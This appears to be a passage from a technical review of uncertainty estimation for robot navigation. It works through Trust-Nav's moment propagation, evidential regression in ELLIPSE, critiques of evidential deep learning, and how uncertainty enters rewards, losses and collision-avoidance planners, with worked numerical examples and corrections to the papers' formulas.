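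Even the approximate posterior is too large to store in full. Trust-Nav's convolutional layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the input. If the input is an image with one channel, these layers hold about 185,000 weights, and a full covariance matrix would have about 17 billion distinct entries. Bockrath and colleagues therefore assume that all weights are independent, within and between layers, and they make many weights share a variance. Their general description has one variance per layer, but their formula for the divergence has one per filter, so the convolutional layers would have either nine or 672 variances in total.

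The independence assumption saves a great deal of memory, but it discards the very information that separates a familiar scan from an unfamiliar one. Suppose a linear unit adds up two neighbouring laser beams, and both beams read 0.5 in all 100 training examples. The data then determine the sum of the two weights closely but reveal nothing about their difference. Let the prior variance be 1 and the noise variance in the training targets 0.01. The variance of the unit's output is then:

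| Scan | Exact posterior | Best independent approximation |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), as in training | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| (0.7, 0.1), unlike training | 0.18 | 0.0002 |

The approximation gives both scans the same variance because the squares of their values have the same sum. That variance is roughly right for the familiar scan and about 900 times too small for the unfamiliar one.

Bockrath and colleagues defend the assumption partly by arguing that it encourages the network to learn features that do not duplicate each other. They also plan to try compressed covariance matrices that keep some correlations. *Full-Covariance Smoothing of Bayesian Neural Networks for Online Adaptation* (2026) already propagates full covariance matrices for each layer's weights and outputs, though it still treats a layer's inputs as independent of its weights.

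### The linear layer and the activation function

Suppose input j of a linear unit has mean u_j and variance v_j, and its weight has mean m_j and variance s_j. If all of these vary independently, the mean of the output z is the sum of m_j u_j, and its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(z) = \sum_j m_j^2 v_j + \sum_j u_j^2 s_j + \sum_j v_j s_j$$

*A Framework for Variational Inference of Lightweight Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) derives this from the rule for the variance of a product and adds a term for uncertainty in the bias (the constant that a unit adds to its sum). The sum with m_j² passes on the uncertainty from earlier layers, the sum with u_j² adds the uncertainty in this layer's own weights, and the remaining sum multiplies the two uncertainties together.

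If two inputs have means 0.5 and 1.0 and variances of 0.02 each, and their weights have means 2 and −1 and variances of 0.01 each, the output has mean zero. Input variance from earlier layers contributes 0.10 to the output variance, this layer's weight variance contributes 0.0125, and the products of the input and weight variances add 0.0004, for a total of about 0.113.

Trust-Nav uses the matrix form of the formula, because the outputs of a layer are correlated even if its weights are not:

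$$\operatorname{Var}(x^\top w) = \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_x\Sigma_w) + \mu_x^\top\Sigma_w\mu_x + \mu_w^\top\Sigma_x\mu_w$$

Here μ and Σ are the mean vector and covariance matrix of the inputs x or the weights w, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The paper's similar formula for the covariance of two different outputs keeps the terms in Σ_w, even though these should vanish when the outputs come from different filters with independent weights.

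After each linear step, an activation function bends the output. Trust-Nav approximates the function by a straight line through the mean:

$$\mu_y \approx F(\mu_z), \qquad \Sigma_y \approx J\,\Sigma_z J^\top$$

where F is the activation function and J contains its slopes at the mean. For a single unit, this multiplies the variance by the square of the slope. *Variational Density Propagation Continual Learning* (2023) uses the same step but keeps only the variances, which is cheaper.

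Approximating an activation function with a straight line can give a poor estimate of the output variance. The common ReLU activation outputs zero for negative values and leaves positive values unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. If z has a mean of −0.1 and a variance of 1, the approximation gives an output variance of zero, but the true variance is about 0.30. If the mean rises to 0.1, the approximation gives a variance of 1, but the true variance is about 0.38. A small change in the scan can therefore make a unit's estimated variance jump between zero and the full variance of its input.

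Bockrath and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can build up in a deep network, but accept them for speed. They plan to try the unscented transformation, which sends a few chosen points through the curve itself. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) offers a more exact approach. In its ReLU tests, its fourth-order formula was off by at most 0.0004, compared with up to 0.116 for an earlier approximation.

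Trust-Nav's uncertainty estimate needs no additional passes, but the claim that it needs no additional computation is too strong, because every layer has to compute a covariance matrix as well as a mean. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026) estimates that full covariances in a transformer, the type of network behind language models, would take 1,000 to 100,000 times the memory of an ordinary pass, so it propagates only variances. Trust-Nav's network is far smaller, so the extra computation and memory may be acceptable on a robot.

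### Trust-Nav and its deterministic twin

Bockrath and colleagues simulated their TurtleBot3 in Gazebo. Its three actions (forward, left and right) each have a fixed speed. The policy and the critic each have ten layers: three convolutional layers with 32 filters of 5 × 5 weights, three with 64 filters of 3 × 3, three with 128 filters of 1 × 1, and a fully connected output layer. Training lasted 200 episodes of 1,500 steps in a noise-free environment.

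The comparison policy, Det-Nav, has the same ten layers with fixed weights. Bockrath and colleagues tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, separately for each policy, and chose 0.0002 for Trust-Nav and 0.001 for Det-Nav. Separate tuning is defensible, since a rate that suits one kind of training may ruin the other, but it means the policies differ in more than their treatment of uncertainty. Trust-Nav's prior also pulls its weights towards zero, and smaller weights can make a network less sensitive to noise even if its variance is never used. Testing a version of Det-Nav with a similar pull on its weights would have shown how much of any advantage comes from this effect.

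The paper states that Trust-Nav also improves on Bayesian policies that rely on sampling, but it reports a comparison only with Det-Nav. It therefore gives no evidence on whether one pass of moment propagation produces a better warning than twenty passes of dropout.

Several details of the set-up are unclear. The paper names both depth images and laser scans as inputs. Depth images are more likely, because the square filters and the pictures of noisy input both fit them and, according to the method section, the camera suited obstacle avoidance better than the laser scanner. The settings also include a replay memory, which stores old experience for reuse, but the printed algorithm learns only from the current step.

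The action is harder to interpret. At each step the algorithm samples from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance that the policy outputs, but the sample is a list of real numbers and the robot needs one of three choices. If the robot used the natural rule of scoring each action and taking the highest, the variance of the scores would not measure how uncertain the choice is, because that also depends on how far apart the mean scores are. For example, if forward has a mean score of 5 and left has a mean score of 1, each with a variance of 1, forward has the higher score in 99.8% of draws. If the means are 1.1 and 1 and each variance is a hundred times smaller, at 0.01, forward has the higher score in only 76% of draws.

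In Trust-Nav, the robot draws its actions from this Gaussian, so the variance that represents the uncertainty of the weights also determines how random its actions are and how widely it explores in training.

### What the variance responds to

The variance formula for a linear unit becomes very simple in the first layer. The observation x is a fixed list of numbers, so its own variance is zero, and only the term for the layer's weights remains. If the weights share a variance s, then

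$$\operatorname{Var}(z) = s\sum_j x_j^2 = s\,\lVert x\rVert^2$$

The variance of a first-layer output is the weight variance times the squared length of the input. In a convolutional layer, the input is the patch of the image under the filter. The formula includes neither the mean weights nor any comparison with the training data. Training can change the weight variance, but afterwards it is the same for every scan.

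With four inputs of 0.5 and a weight variance of 0.01, the squared length of the input is 4 × 0.25 = 1, so the output variance is 0.01. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest level Bockrath and colleagues tested, adds 0.25 to the expected square of each input. If the noisy values aren't clipped, the squared length then averages 2 and the output variance averages 0.02. The output variance is zero when every input is zero.

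| Input | Squared length | First-layer variance |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, four values of 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 |
| With noise, unclipped | 2 on average | 0.02 on average |
| With noise, clipped to 0–1 | about 1.5 on average | about 0.015 on average |
| All black | 0 | 0 |
| Every value raised by 0.1 | 1.44 | 0.0144 |
| Every value lowered by 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.0064 |

These figures come from the formula without biases, not from measurements of Trust-Nav. An uncertain bias would add a constant, so an all-black image would have a small variance instead of zero, still the lowest value the layer can produce.

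The last two rows matter for attacks because an FGSM attack with ε = 0.1 moves every value up or down by 0.1. It can therefore raise or lower the first-layer variance, whichever helps the attacker.

Later layers complicate the relationship because they weight some features more heavily than others. With ReLU activations and no biases, however, the action variance still depends on input size. Doubling every input value doubles the mean of every unit in every layer and quadruples its variance, so the final action variance is four times as large. The scores of the three actions double, and so does their spread, so the highest-scoring action and the probability of choosing each action stay the same. An alarm based on the action variance could therefore go off even though the policy's behaviour had not changed.

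The opposite error, low variance on a bad input, is more dangerous. In the same network, an all-black image produces zeros in every layer and an action variance of exactly zero. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi used such an image to simulate a dead camera. A monitor that stopped the robot when the variance was high would treat this image as the most trustworthy input possible.

With range sensors, the uncertainty estimate can be much lower next to a wall, where a wrong command does the most damage, than in open space. If the software scales distances so that 1 is the sensor's maximum range, four readings of 0.9 in open space give a first-layer variance of about 0.032. Four readings of 0.1 near a wall give 0.0004, which is about 80 times lower.

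Dropout has a related weakness, but its formula multiplies each squared input by the square of the unit's weight, so inputs the unit has learned to ignore contribute little. In Trust-Nav's first layer, by contrast, noise in an irrelevant corner of the image contributes as much as noise in front of the robot.

Bockrath and colleagues observed that the action variance rose under heavy noise. They explain that the weight variances filter the input's features by importance, so corrupted features increase the uncertainty. There may be a simpler explanation in the first layer, where zero-mean random noise makes the input vector longer and raises the variance by a fraction equal to the noise power divided by the signal power. The increase is 1% when the signal has 100 times the power of the noise and 100% when their powers are equal. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by scaling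 each noisy image vector back to its original length and checking whether the action variance still rises.

### Evidential regression

An evidential network leaves its weights fixed. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) introduced the version for continuous outputs. Instead of a single mean μ and variance σ² for a heading change, the network outputs a distribution over their possible values, in other words a distribution over distributions. For a single quantity this is the Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution, which has four parameters: γ, ν, α and β. The prediction is γ, and the uncertainties are

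$$u^{\text{al}} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad u^{\text{ep}} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

In Bayesian statistics, ν acts as a number of earlier measurements of the mean, and 2α as a number of earlier measurements of the variance, so a larger ν means less epistemic uncertainty. If the network outputs α = 3, β = 0.005 and ν = 10, the aleatoric variance of the heading is 0.0025 rad² and the epistemic variance is 0.00025 rad². With ν = 0.03, the epistemic variance would be about 0.083 rad², similar to that of the three disagreeing networks in the earlier steering example. But these measurements are virtual, because the network computes ν from the scan, as it does the heading, without counting similar scans in its training data.

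Training uses ordinary pairs of inputs and correct answers y. If μ and σ² are uncertain in this way, y follows a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the Gaussian. The loss is the negative log-probability of y under that curve, plus a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \operatorname{St}(y) + \lambda\,|y-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha)$$

The penalty discourages the network from outputting a lot of evidence when its prediction is wrong. The engineer sets the penalty's strength, λ. Training this way requires a correct answer y, so it suits policies that imitate demonstrations. A policy trained by reward alone has no correct command to use as y.

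### ELLIPSE on the stairs

*ELLIPSE* applies the method to a legged robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot, which climbs staircases using a laser scanner. The network learned from human demonstrations to predict five waypoints at half-metre intervals. Because each waypoint has two coordinates, ELLIPSE uses the multivariate method from *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert and Lavin, 2021). For each waypoint the network outputs seven numbers: two for the position, three for the size and tilt of an uncertainty ellipse, and two that serve as evidence. The loss is the negative log-probability of the demonstrated waypoints under the resulting two-dimensional Student-t distribution.

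Its developers report that a network trained this way can stay confident when it is badly wrong, because it learns its uncertainty from its errors on familiar data. They deal with this in two steps. Before training, they combine neighbouring laser scans into a dense map and use it to generate the scan the robot would have received from a slightly different pose, shifted sideways by up to 0.2 m or turned by up to 30 degrees. Each original example yields eight such scans, with waypoints that lead back to the demonstrated path.

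After training, they recalibrate the ellipses on separate data. For each true waypoint w they compute its distance from the predicted position μ̂, measured relative to the predicted scale matrix S:

$$r^2 = (w-\hat\mu)^\top S^{-1}(w-\hat\mu)$$

They convert r² into the probability content of the smallest predicted ellipse that reaches the true waypoint. If the uncertainty is accurate, 50% of the true waypoints lie inside their 50% ellipses and 90% inside their 90% ellipses. If the 98% ellipses contain only 90% of the true waypoints, the robot should use the 98% ellipse whenever the planner needs 90% coverage. Isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases, finds this correction for every level.

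Recalibration corrects the typical size of the ellipses but preserves their ranking. If the network gives a wrong waypoint a smaller ellipse than a right one, it will usually still do so after recalibration. The correction also assumes that errors during deployment are about as large as those on the calibration data.

The developers collected demonstrations on 25 staircases, trained on 21 and tested on the other four. They counted how often a person had to intervene while the robot climbed them:

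| | Coordinates predicted jointly | Coordinates predicted separately |
|---|---|---|
| With generated viewpoints | 1 | 3 |
| Without generated viewpoints | 8 | 11 |

A standard perception network that also used three cameras needed eight interventions, but it lacked the generated viewpoints and ran at only about 4 Hz. The generated viewpoints had a large effect in both columns, although the counts are small. The robot followed the predicted waypoints in this test without using their uncertainty, so the single intervention is evidence for better waypoints but provides little evidence about the evidential estimate.

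The coverage test does measure the uncertainty. The developers calibrated on two of the test staircases, let the robot climb the other two, and checked how often the 90% ellipses contained the true waypoint. Each range covers the five waypoints:

| Training | Calibration | Coverage | Ellipse area (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With generated viewpoints | With generated viewpoints | 84–92% | 0.10–0.88 |
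| Without | Without | 49–73% | 0.06–0.69 |
| Without | With generated viewpoints | 73–91% | 0.22–1.52 |

Without the generated viewpoints, ellipses meant to contain 90% of waypoints missed between a quarter and a half of them, even after calibration. Calibrating on broader data helped, mainly by making the ellipses much larger. The full method did best, but the 84% coverage is for the nearest waypoint, which the robot reaches first. A rival method that keeps adjusting its ellipses during the climb reached 86–88%, but it needed the true waypoints as it went, which a working robot would not have.

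ELLIPSE's motion planner can also use the ellipses. It compares many simulated paths and normally penalises those that stray from the waypoints. When the longer half-axis of an ellipse exceeds 0.2 m, the planner relaxes the penalty for that waypoint. The published rule is meant to relax it more as the uncertainty grows, but with the developers' exponent of 2, the extra relaxation is always a factor of 25, so the rule works like a switch at 0.2 m. The planner also keeps the last few predictions, so that an earlier waypoint with low uncertainty can outweigh a new one with high uncertainty. In the published examples, this kept the robot nearer the centre of the stairs. When the network had trained without the generated viewpoints, the robot still hit obstacles, because the network predicted wrong waypoints with low uncertainty.

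### Does evidence measure ignorance?

The main published objection to evidential regression is that training does not determine the epistemic estimate. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, point out that the Student-t distribution has only three parameters, while the network outputs four. Different outputs can therefore fit the data equally well. With α = 3, these two produce exactly the same distribution for the heading:

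| | ν = 10, β = 0.005 | ν = 0.1, β = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric variance (rad²) | 0.0025 | 0.00025 |
| Epistemic variance (rad²) | 0.00025 | 0.0025 |
| Total (rad²) | 0.00275 | 0.00275 |

The values for the two kinds of uncertainty are swapped between the columns, and no amount of data could show which column is right. The penalty in the loss does not identify the right column either, because it decreases with less evidence whatever the data. The optimiser can therefore keep lowering ν and adjust β to preserve the fit.

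Evidential networks tend to give high epistemic uncertainty where they had no training data. To find out why, Meinert and colleagues trained 50 small networks on 1,000 points from the curve y = x³, with noise of standard deviation 3. The penalty pushes ν down in proportion to the current error, so ν fell fastest where the networks were furthest from the curve. The errors in the first few rounds of training largely determined how low it ended up. The epistemic estimate thus reflected how quickly the networks had learned each part of the curve. The aleatoric estimate peaked at about 0.7, although the true noise was 3 everywhere. Meinert and colleagues therefore call the method a heuristic whose epistemic values are meaningful only relative to each other.

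They propose using the width of the Student-t distribution as the aleatoric uncertainty and 1/√ν as the epistemic uncertainty. They found that noise can inflate the epistemic estimate when its level varies across the data, because large errors in noisy regions reduce the evidence there. Dividing each error by the predicted width before applying the penalty reduced this effect. For a robot whose laser is noisier on dark or shiny surfaces, the effect would make a known sensor problem look like a lack of training.

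Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, extend the objection to classification and counts. They compare evidential estimates with the spread of predictions from many ordinary networks, each trained on a fresh sample of data. In a simple classification task with 100 such networks, the evidential estimates differed substantially from the spread, especially where there was no training data. They also show that the penalty strength λ fixes an "uncertainty budget", the total epistemic uncertainty over the training data, so the level of the estimate depends on the engineer's choice of λ as well as on how much the network has learned.

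One reply is that many applications need only a ranking. Jürgens and colleagues concede that detecting out-of-distribution inputs only requires unfamiliar inputs to score higher than familiar ones, which probably explains why evidential methods do well on such tasks. *ELECTRIC* (2026), which applies evidential regression to medical CT images, treats the outputs as operational quantities to be validated by calibration, correlation with actual errors and better final images. On a robot, this means that engineers have to find a safe threshold by comparing the estimate with real failures, rather than derive it from the formula. If they change λ, they have to find the threshold again.

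The reply works particularly well for ELLIPSE, because its planner and calibration use the whole Student-t distribution rather than the epistemic part alone. Swapping the two kinds of uncertainty, as in the table, would leave every ellipse unchanged. Operators therefore cannot tell from a wide ellipse whether they need a better sensor or more demonstrations.

In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) offer a more theoretical reply for classification. They describe the evidence as a count of imaginary observations that the network adds to a prior. With three actions and a prior count of one for each, evidence of 7 for forward and none for the turns gives a total of 10. The uncertainty is the prior's share of that total, 3/10. They argue that this measures distributional uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the right action probabilities for a given input,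 and that it was never meant to measure uncertainty about the weights.

This gives the estimate a coherent meaning, but Liu and colleagues concede most of the objection. They accept that an evidential network replaces the whole posterior over weights with a single set, and that its uncertainty need not fall to zero even with unlimited data. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a review, raises the same doubt about both the regression and classification versions. The single set of weights is dangerous in practice because, in an unfamiliar building, the network has to extrapolate its evidence just as it extrapolates its command, and nothing forces the evidence to be low. With a group of separately trained networks, differences between their outputs can at least reveal the uncertainty.

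Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that evidential methods succeed at practical tasks despite poor uncertainty estimates. They found that accounting for uncertainty about the model improves both the estimates and the results, but this also requires more computation, which ELLIPSE's developers wanted to avoid when they rejected ensembles.

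## Uncertainty in the reward, the cost and the loss

An uncertainty estimate changes how a robot drives only if training or planning uses it. Engineers can put the estimate in the loss that adjusts the policy's weights, in the reward, or in the cost that a planner uses to compare possible moves. They can also give it to the policy as an extra input and let the policy learn how to use it. A term in the loss can shape the estimate without making the robot more careful, whereas a term in the reward or the cost makes the robot avoid high estimates. Avoiding them helps only if a low estimate means low danger.

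### Trust-Nav's actor loss

Bockrath and colleagues train Trust-Nav's policy with the objective

$$L_{\text{actor}} = \sum_t \delta_t\,\mathbb{E}_{W\sim q}\left[\log p(a_t \mid s_t, W)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[q \,\|\, p_0\right]$$

Here δ is the critic's temporal difference error, q is the current distribution over the weights W, p₀ is the prior, and β > 0 sets the strength of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) term. The paper calls this a loss, but training should maximize it. Maximizing the sum raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the critic predicted and lowers the probability of the others.

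The KL term pulls the weights towards the prior. For one weight with mean m and variance s, and a prior variance of c, it equals ½(m²/c + s/c − 1 − log(s/c)). With m = 0 and c = 1, the term is 1.8 for a weight variance of 0.01 and zero for a variance of 1. Without this term, the variances could shrink to zero and make the policy deterministic.

To compute the expected log-likelihood, Bockrath and colleagues use the Gaussian whose mean μ and variance σ² come from moment propagation. For a single action value, leaving out a constant, this gives

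$$\ell = -\frac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma^2 + \frac{(a-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}\right], \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \sigma^2} = \frac{(a-\mu)^2-\sigma^2}{2\sigma^4}$$

The derivative is negative when the action fell within one standard deviation of the mean and positive when it fell further out. Multiplying by δ gives four cases:

| | Action within one standard deviation | Action further out |
|---|---|---|
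| Better than predicted | Variance falls | Variance rises |
| Worse than predicted | Variance rises | Variance falls |

An ordinary exploration variance shrinks where commands near the mean do better than commands far from it. If several commands work equally well in a scene, the updates to the variance cancel on average, and it stays the same even after a thousand visits.

More experience does not necessarily reduce the weight variance either. In ordinary variational inference, each new observation adds a log-likelihood term while the KL term appears only once, so the data come to outweigh the prior. Trust-Nav's printed algorithm subtracts the whole KL term at every step. The data and prior terms then grow at the same rate, so a policy trained for 2,000 episodes could settle at the same weight variance as one trained for 200. The summed formula above has only one KL term, so it would do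 better here, at least while the temporal difference errors stay large.

### Where the Jensen bound fails

The policy's real probability for an action is an average over the weights, π(a|s) = E[p(a|s,W)]. Because the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{W\sim q}\left[\log p(a \mid s, W)\right]$$

Bockrath and colleagues replace the left side with the right, arguing that raising a lower bound also raises the guaranteed minimum of log π. This works when δ is positive. When δ is negative, multiplying by it reverses the inequality, so the right side becomes an upper bound, and raising it does not guarantee any increase in the left side.

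Suppose two weight settings are equally likely, and the robot has just taken an action with δ = −2. The update should make that action less probable.

| | Probability under each setting | Average probability | δ log π | δ times average log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.39 | 2.41 |
| After | 0.999, 0.05 | 0.52 | 1.29 | 3.00 |

The replacement objective rises from 2.41 to 3.00 even though the bad action has become more probable. The increase comes entirely from the growing disagreement between the two settings.

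Trust-Nav probably avoids this problem. The robot draws its action from the same propagated Gaussian that supplies ℓ, so ℓ is the log-probability of the action under the policy the robot follows. Weighting it by δ then gives an ordinary policy gradient, which is valid for either sign. The flaw is therefore only in the justification. But without the bound, the method is a standard actor-critic with a penalty that keeps the weights near a prior, and there is less reason to treat its variance as a Bayesian measure of ignorance.

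The printed algorithm also has a sign error. It subtracts the learning rate times the gradient, which decreases the objective when it should increase it. In the earlier example of a left turn with δ = −2.87, this update would make the turn more likely and push the weights away from the prior. Trust-Nav's rewards rose during training, so the code presumably minimises the negative of the objective. An implementation based on the paper needs the opposite sign.

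### Critic disagreement in adversarial training

The critic's uncertainty can also be used in the loss. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to stabilise robust adversarial training, in which a policy learns to earn a reward r while an adversary, which earns −r, learns to disrupt it. Each trains in turn while the other stays fixed. Because the opponent keeps changing, the critic's estimates fluctuate and training can collapse.

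UACER gives each side five critics with different starting weights and randomly assigned activation functions. It combines their values for an action into

$$Q = \mu_Q + \beta(n)\,\sigma_Q, \qquad \beta(n) = 0.85\,e^{-3n/N} + 0.15$$

where μ_Q and σ_Q are the mean and standard deviation over the critics, n is the current iteration and N, the total, is 200. The weight β starts at 1, drops to 0.34 halfway through and ends at 0.19. This value trains both the policy and the critics.

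If all five critics assign one action a value of 10 and assign another 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13, the second action has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 3.16. It scores 12.2 at the start and 9.6 at the end, and ranks above the first action until about iteration 109. Disagreement between critics therefore acts as a bonus that leads the policy to try such actions early on, when the experience can still reduce the disagreement.

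Wu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated bodies, none of them a navigating robot. After training they froze each policy, trained a new adversary against it and measured the return:

| Task | UACER | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 334.8 ± 6.9 | 111.4 ± 189.5 |
| Two-legged walker | 342.0 ± 8.5 | 257.7 ± 50.3 |
| One-legged hopper | 96.6 ± 17.5 | 15.2 ± 14.1 |
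| Running cheetah | 312.6 ± 30.4 | 292.9 ± 42.1 |

The paper labels the ± figures as standard errors over five training runs. The standard error of returns that are never negative cannot exceed their mean, so 189.5 is probably a standard deviation. The advantage is clear on the first three tasks and small on the cheetah.

The bonus itself seems to matter, since subtracting the disagreement instead of adding it gave worse results on all four tasks, and on the hopper the decaying bonus beat both a plain average and a constant bonus. The convergence theorem adds little. In the theorem, the bonus shrinks to its floor as training lengthens, but β depends on the fraction n/N, so β ends at 0.19 however long training lasts. The proof also treats the average of five critics as the true value.

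The adversary in these tests pushed on feet, torsos and the pole but did not alter sensor readings. The finished policy has only one actor and outputs no uncertainty estimate, so a robot trained this way would have no warning signal to act on.

### Trust-Nav's reward

Trust-Nav uses a different uncertainty in its reward, that of the robot's position and map. Bockrath and colleagues define the reward as

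$$r = \begin{cases} -100 & \text{after a collision} \\ 1 + \tanh\left(\zeta / f_D(\Sigma)\right) & \text{for going straight} \\ -0.1 + \tanh\left(\zeta / f_D(\Sigma)\right) & \text{for turning} \end{cases}$$

$$f_D(\Sigma) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\lambda_i\right)$$

Σ is the covariance of the estimated position and map, and its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_d, are the variances along the main axes of the uncertainty. f_D is the geometric mean of these eigenvalues, a measure known as D-optimality in the statistical theory of experimental design. The engineer chooses the scale ζ. The reward does not include the covariance of the action, so a robot receives the same reward whether it is sure or very unsure of its command.

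With eigenvalues of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09 and a scale of 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.033 and the bonus is tanh(0.303), or about 0.29. The other rows change the covariance:

| Eigenvalues | Geometric mean | Bonus | Straight | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 | 0.033 | 0.29 | 1.29 | 0.19 |
| All three quadrupled | 0.132 | 0.08 | 1.08 | −0.02 |
| A fourth added, equal to 1 | 0.077 | 0.13 | 1.13 | 0.03 |
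| The smallest cut to 0.00001 | 0.0033 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.90 |

Quadrupling the covariance reduces the bonus to about 0.08. The term therefore rewards low uncertainty, although the paper calls it an exploration bonus and describes it as extra reward for entering unmapped areas. Entering such an area might have the effect shown in the row with a fourth eigenvalue, where the robot discovers something whose position it knows poorly and its bonus drops by more than half.

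The formula rewards the level of uncertainty at every step, so a robot can collect the bonus by driving back and forth through a well-mapped room without learning anything. Keeping the covariance low over a whole run may still require the robot to explore and to return to familiar places to correct its position, and so build a better map. But rewarding the reduction in f_D from one step to the next would match the stated aim more closely.

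The geometric mean causes another problem, because one very small eigenvalue can make it small even when the others are large. In the last row, one direction has become extremely certain and the other two are no better than before, yet the bonus is close to its maximum. Bockrath and colleagues chose D-optimality because it takes every direction into account. They rejected the average variance, which would barely have changed in this case.

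### The variance of a predicted collision

Planners can use uncertainty more directly, by adding it to the cost of each candidate move. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) does this for a quadrotor. Its network takes a greyscale image, 16 pixels square, and a planned series of velocities, and predicts whether the quadrotor will collide within the planned period. The planner scores 190 straight paths at various angles and speeds, flies the first step of the lowest-cost path, and plans again.

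The network first computes a score f, which the logistic function L turns into a probability. To obtain a mean and a variance for the score, Kahn and colleagues combine dropout with bootstrapping, which trains several networks on different random resamples of the same data. They then use

$$\tilde{P} = L\left(\mathbb{E}[f] + \lambda\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}[f]}\right), \qquad C = C_{\text{task}} + \tilde{P}\,k\,\lVert v\rVert^2$$

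where v is the velocity and λ and k are weights chosen by the engineer. An uncertain network raises the assumed collision probability, and the squared speed makes slow flight the cheapest response. For example, let the mean score be −3, λ = 1 and k = 10, and let the task cost be the squared shortfall from a target speed of 0.5 m/s. If the collision probability is the same at every speed, the cheapest speeds are:

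| Standard deviation of the score | Assumed collision probability | Cheapest speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.047 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.076 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

This caution also helps during training, because the network can learn about collisions only from actual collisions, and this cost function keeps the early ones at low speed. The aircraft speeds up as the networks' predictions begin to agree.

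Kahn and colleagues compared the method with a planner that replaced the uncertainty term in the score with a constant. This control is necessary because any robot that always slows down will crash more gently. They ran each setting five times with a simulated quadrotor and one cylindrical obstacle, and plotted crash speed against forward progress. They report that the uncertainty term gave a more effective trade-off than the constant. They used 50 resampled networks in simulation, but there was time to run only five on the real aircraft, which they acknowledge often gives inaccurate estimates.

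Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, extended the idea to moving obstacles such as pedestrians. Their planner chooses among eleven headings within 30 degrees of straight ahead by minimising

$$200\operatorname{Var}(P) + 25\,\mathbb{E}[P] + 2\,t_{\text{goal}}$$

P is the predicted collision probability, with its mean and variance taken over 20 dropout passes through each of five networks, and t_goal is the estimated time to the goal. The penalty does not include speed because slowing down is not always safe, for instance on a highway, so the robot steers away from the uncertain direction instead.

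The weights determine how the planner trades uncertainty against travel time. If three predictions for a heading are all 0.1, their variance is zero. If they are 0, 0 and 0.3, the mean is still 0.1, but the variance is 0.02, which adds 4 to the cost. The planner would accept up to two more seconds of travel to avoid that disagreement.

Kahn and colleagues had argued against using the variance of the probability itself, because the logistic curve is almost flat near 0 and 1, so large differences between scores can become tiny differences in probability. Scores of −11, −8 and −5 differ widely, but all three correspond to probabilities below 0.7%, and the penalty of Lütjens and colleagues would be about 0.002. Under the formula of Kahn and colleagues, with λ = 1, the same spread makes the assumed probability about twelve times as large. The variance of the probability therefore gives the least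 warning in the dangerous case, when a network wrongly predicts safety with high confidence.

Lütjens and colleagues trained their networks with clean observations of one cooperative obstacle, then disturbed the observations in four ways. They report the variance summed over the eleven headings, which we can also divide by eleven:

| Observations | Summed variance | Per heading |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.363 | 0.033 |
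| Noise with standard deviation 0.5 (m and m/s) | 0.820 | 0.075 |
| Obstacle's velocity hidden | 1.37 | 0.125 |
| 20% of observations dropped | 1.93 | 0.175 |
| Obstacle's position hidden | 2.41 | 0.219 |

Under noise, and with either position or velocity hidden, the robot had fewer collisions than one with no variance penalty. With dropped observations, the two robots collided about equally often, although uncertainty was more than five times its normal level.

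An uncertainty estimate can be excellent at detecting a sensor fault and still be nearly useless for choosing where to steer, because the planner only compares headings, and a penalty that is equal for all of them does not affect its choice. The variance of a probability cannot exceed about 0.25, so averages of 0.175 or 0.219 leave little room for one heading to stand out from the rest.

In another test, the obstacle was uncooperative, like the pedestrian on a personal vehicle in the paper's opening example, but the uncertainty did not rise significantly. Lütjens and colleagues suggest that the dropout estimates were overconfident, or that the behaviour was not new to the networks, since cooperative obstacles also move in straight lines when they are far away. In either case, a variance penalty cannot make the robot cautious about a danger that does not raise the variance.

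### Noisy commands near unpredictable obstacles

The planners above add a penalty and leave the commands exact. Fan and colleagues instead make the commands noisier, using the fixed formula described earlier, when a second network's prediction of the next laser scan is uncertain. That network learns the aleatoric uncertainty of the scene from about 25,000 recorded trajectories. Its loss divides each prediction error by the predicted variance and adds the logarithm of the variance, which penalizes predicting a high variance everywhere or a low variance where the errors are large.

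If a robot's commands are noisy near an unpredictable obstacle, it will sometimes hit the obstacle during training unless it leaves more room, so training shifts the mean command away from the obstacle. The negative entropy temperature also penalises the noise. Since the policy cannot change the variance formula, it can reduce this penalty only by steering the robot somewhere more predictable.

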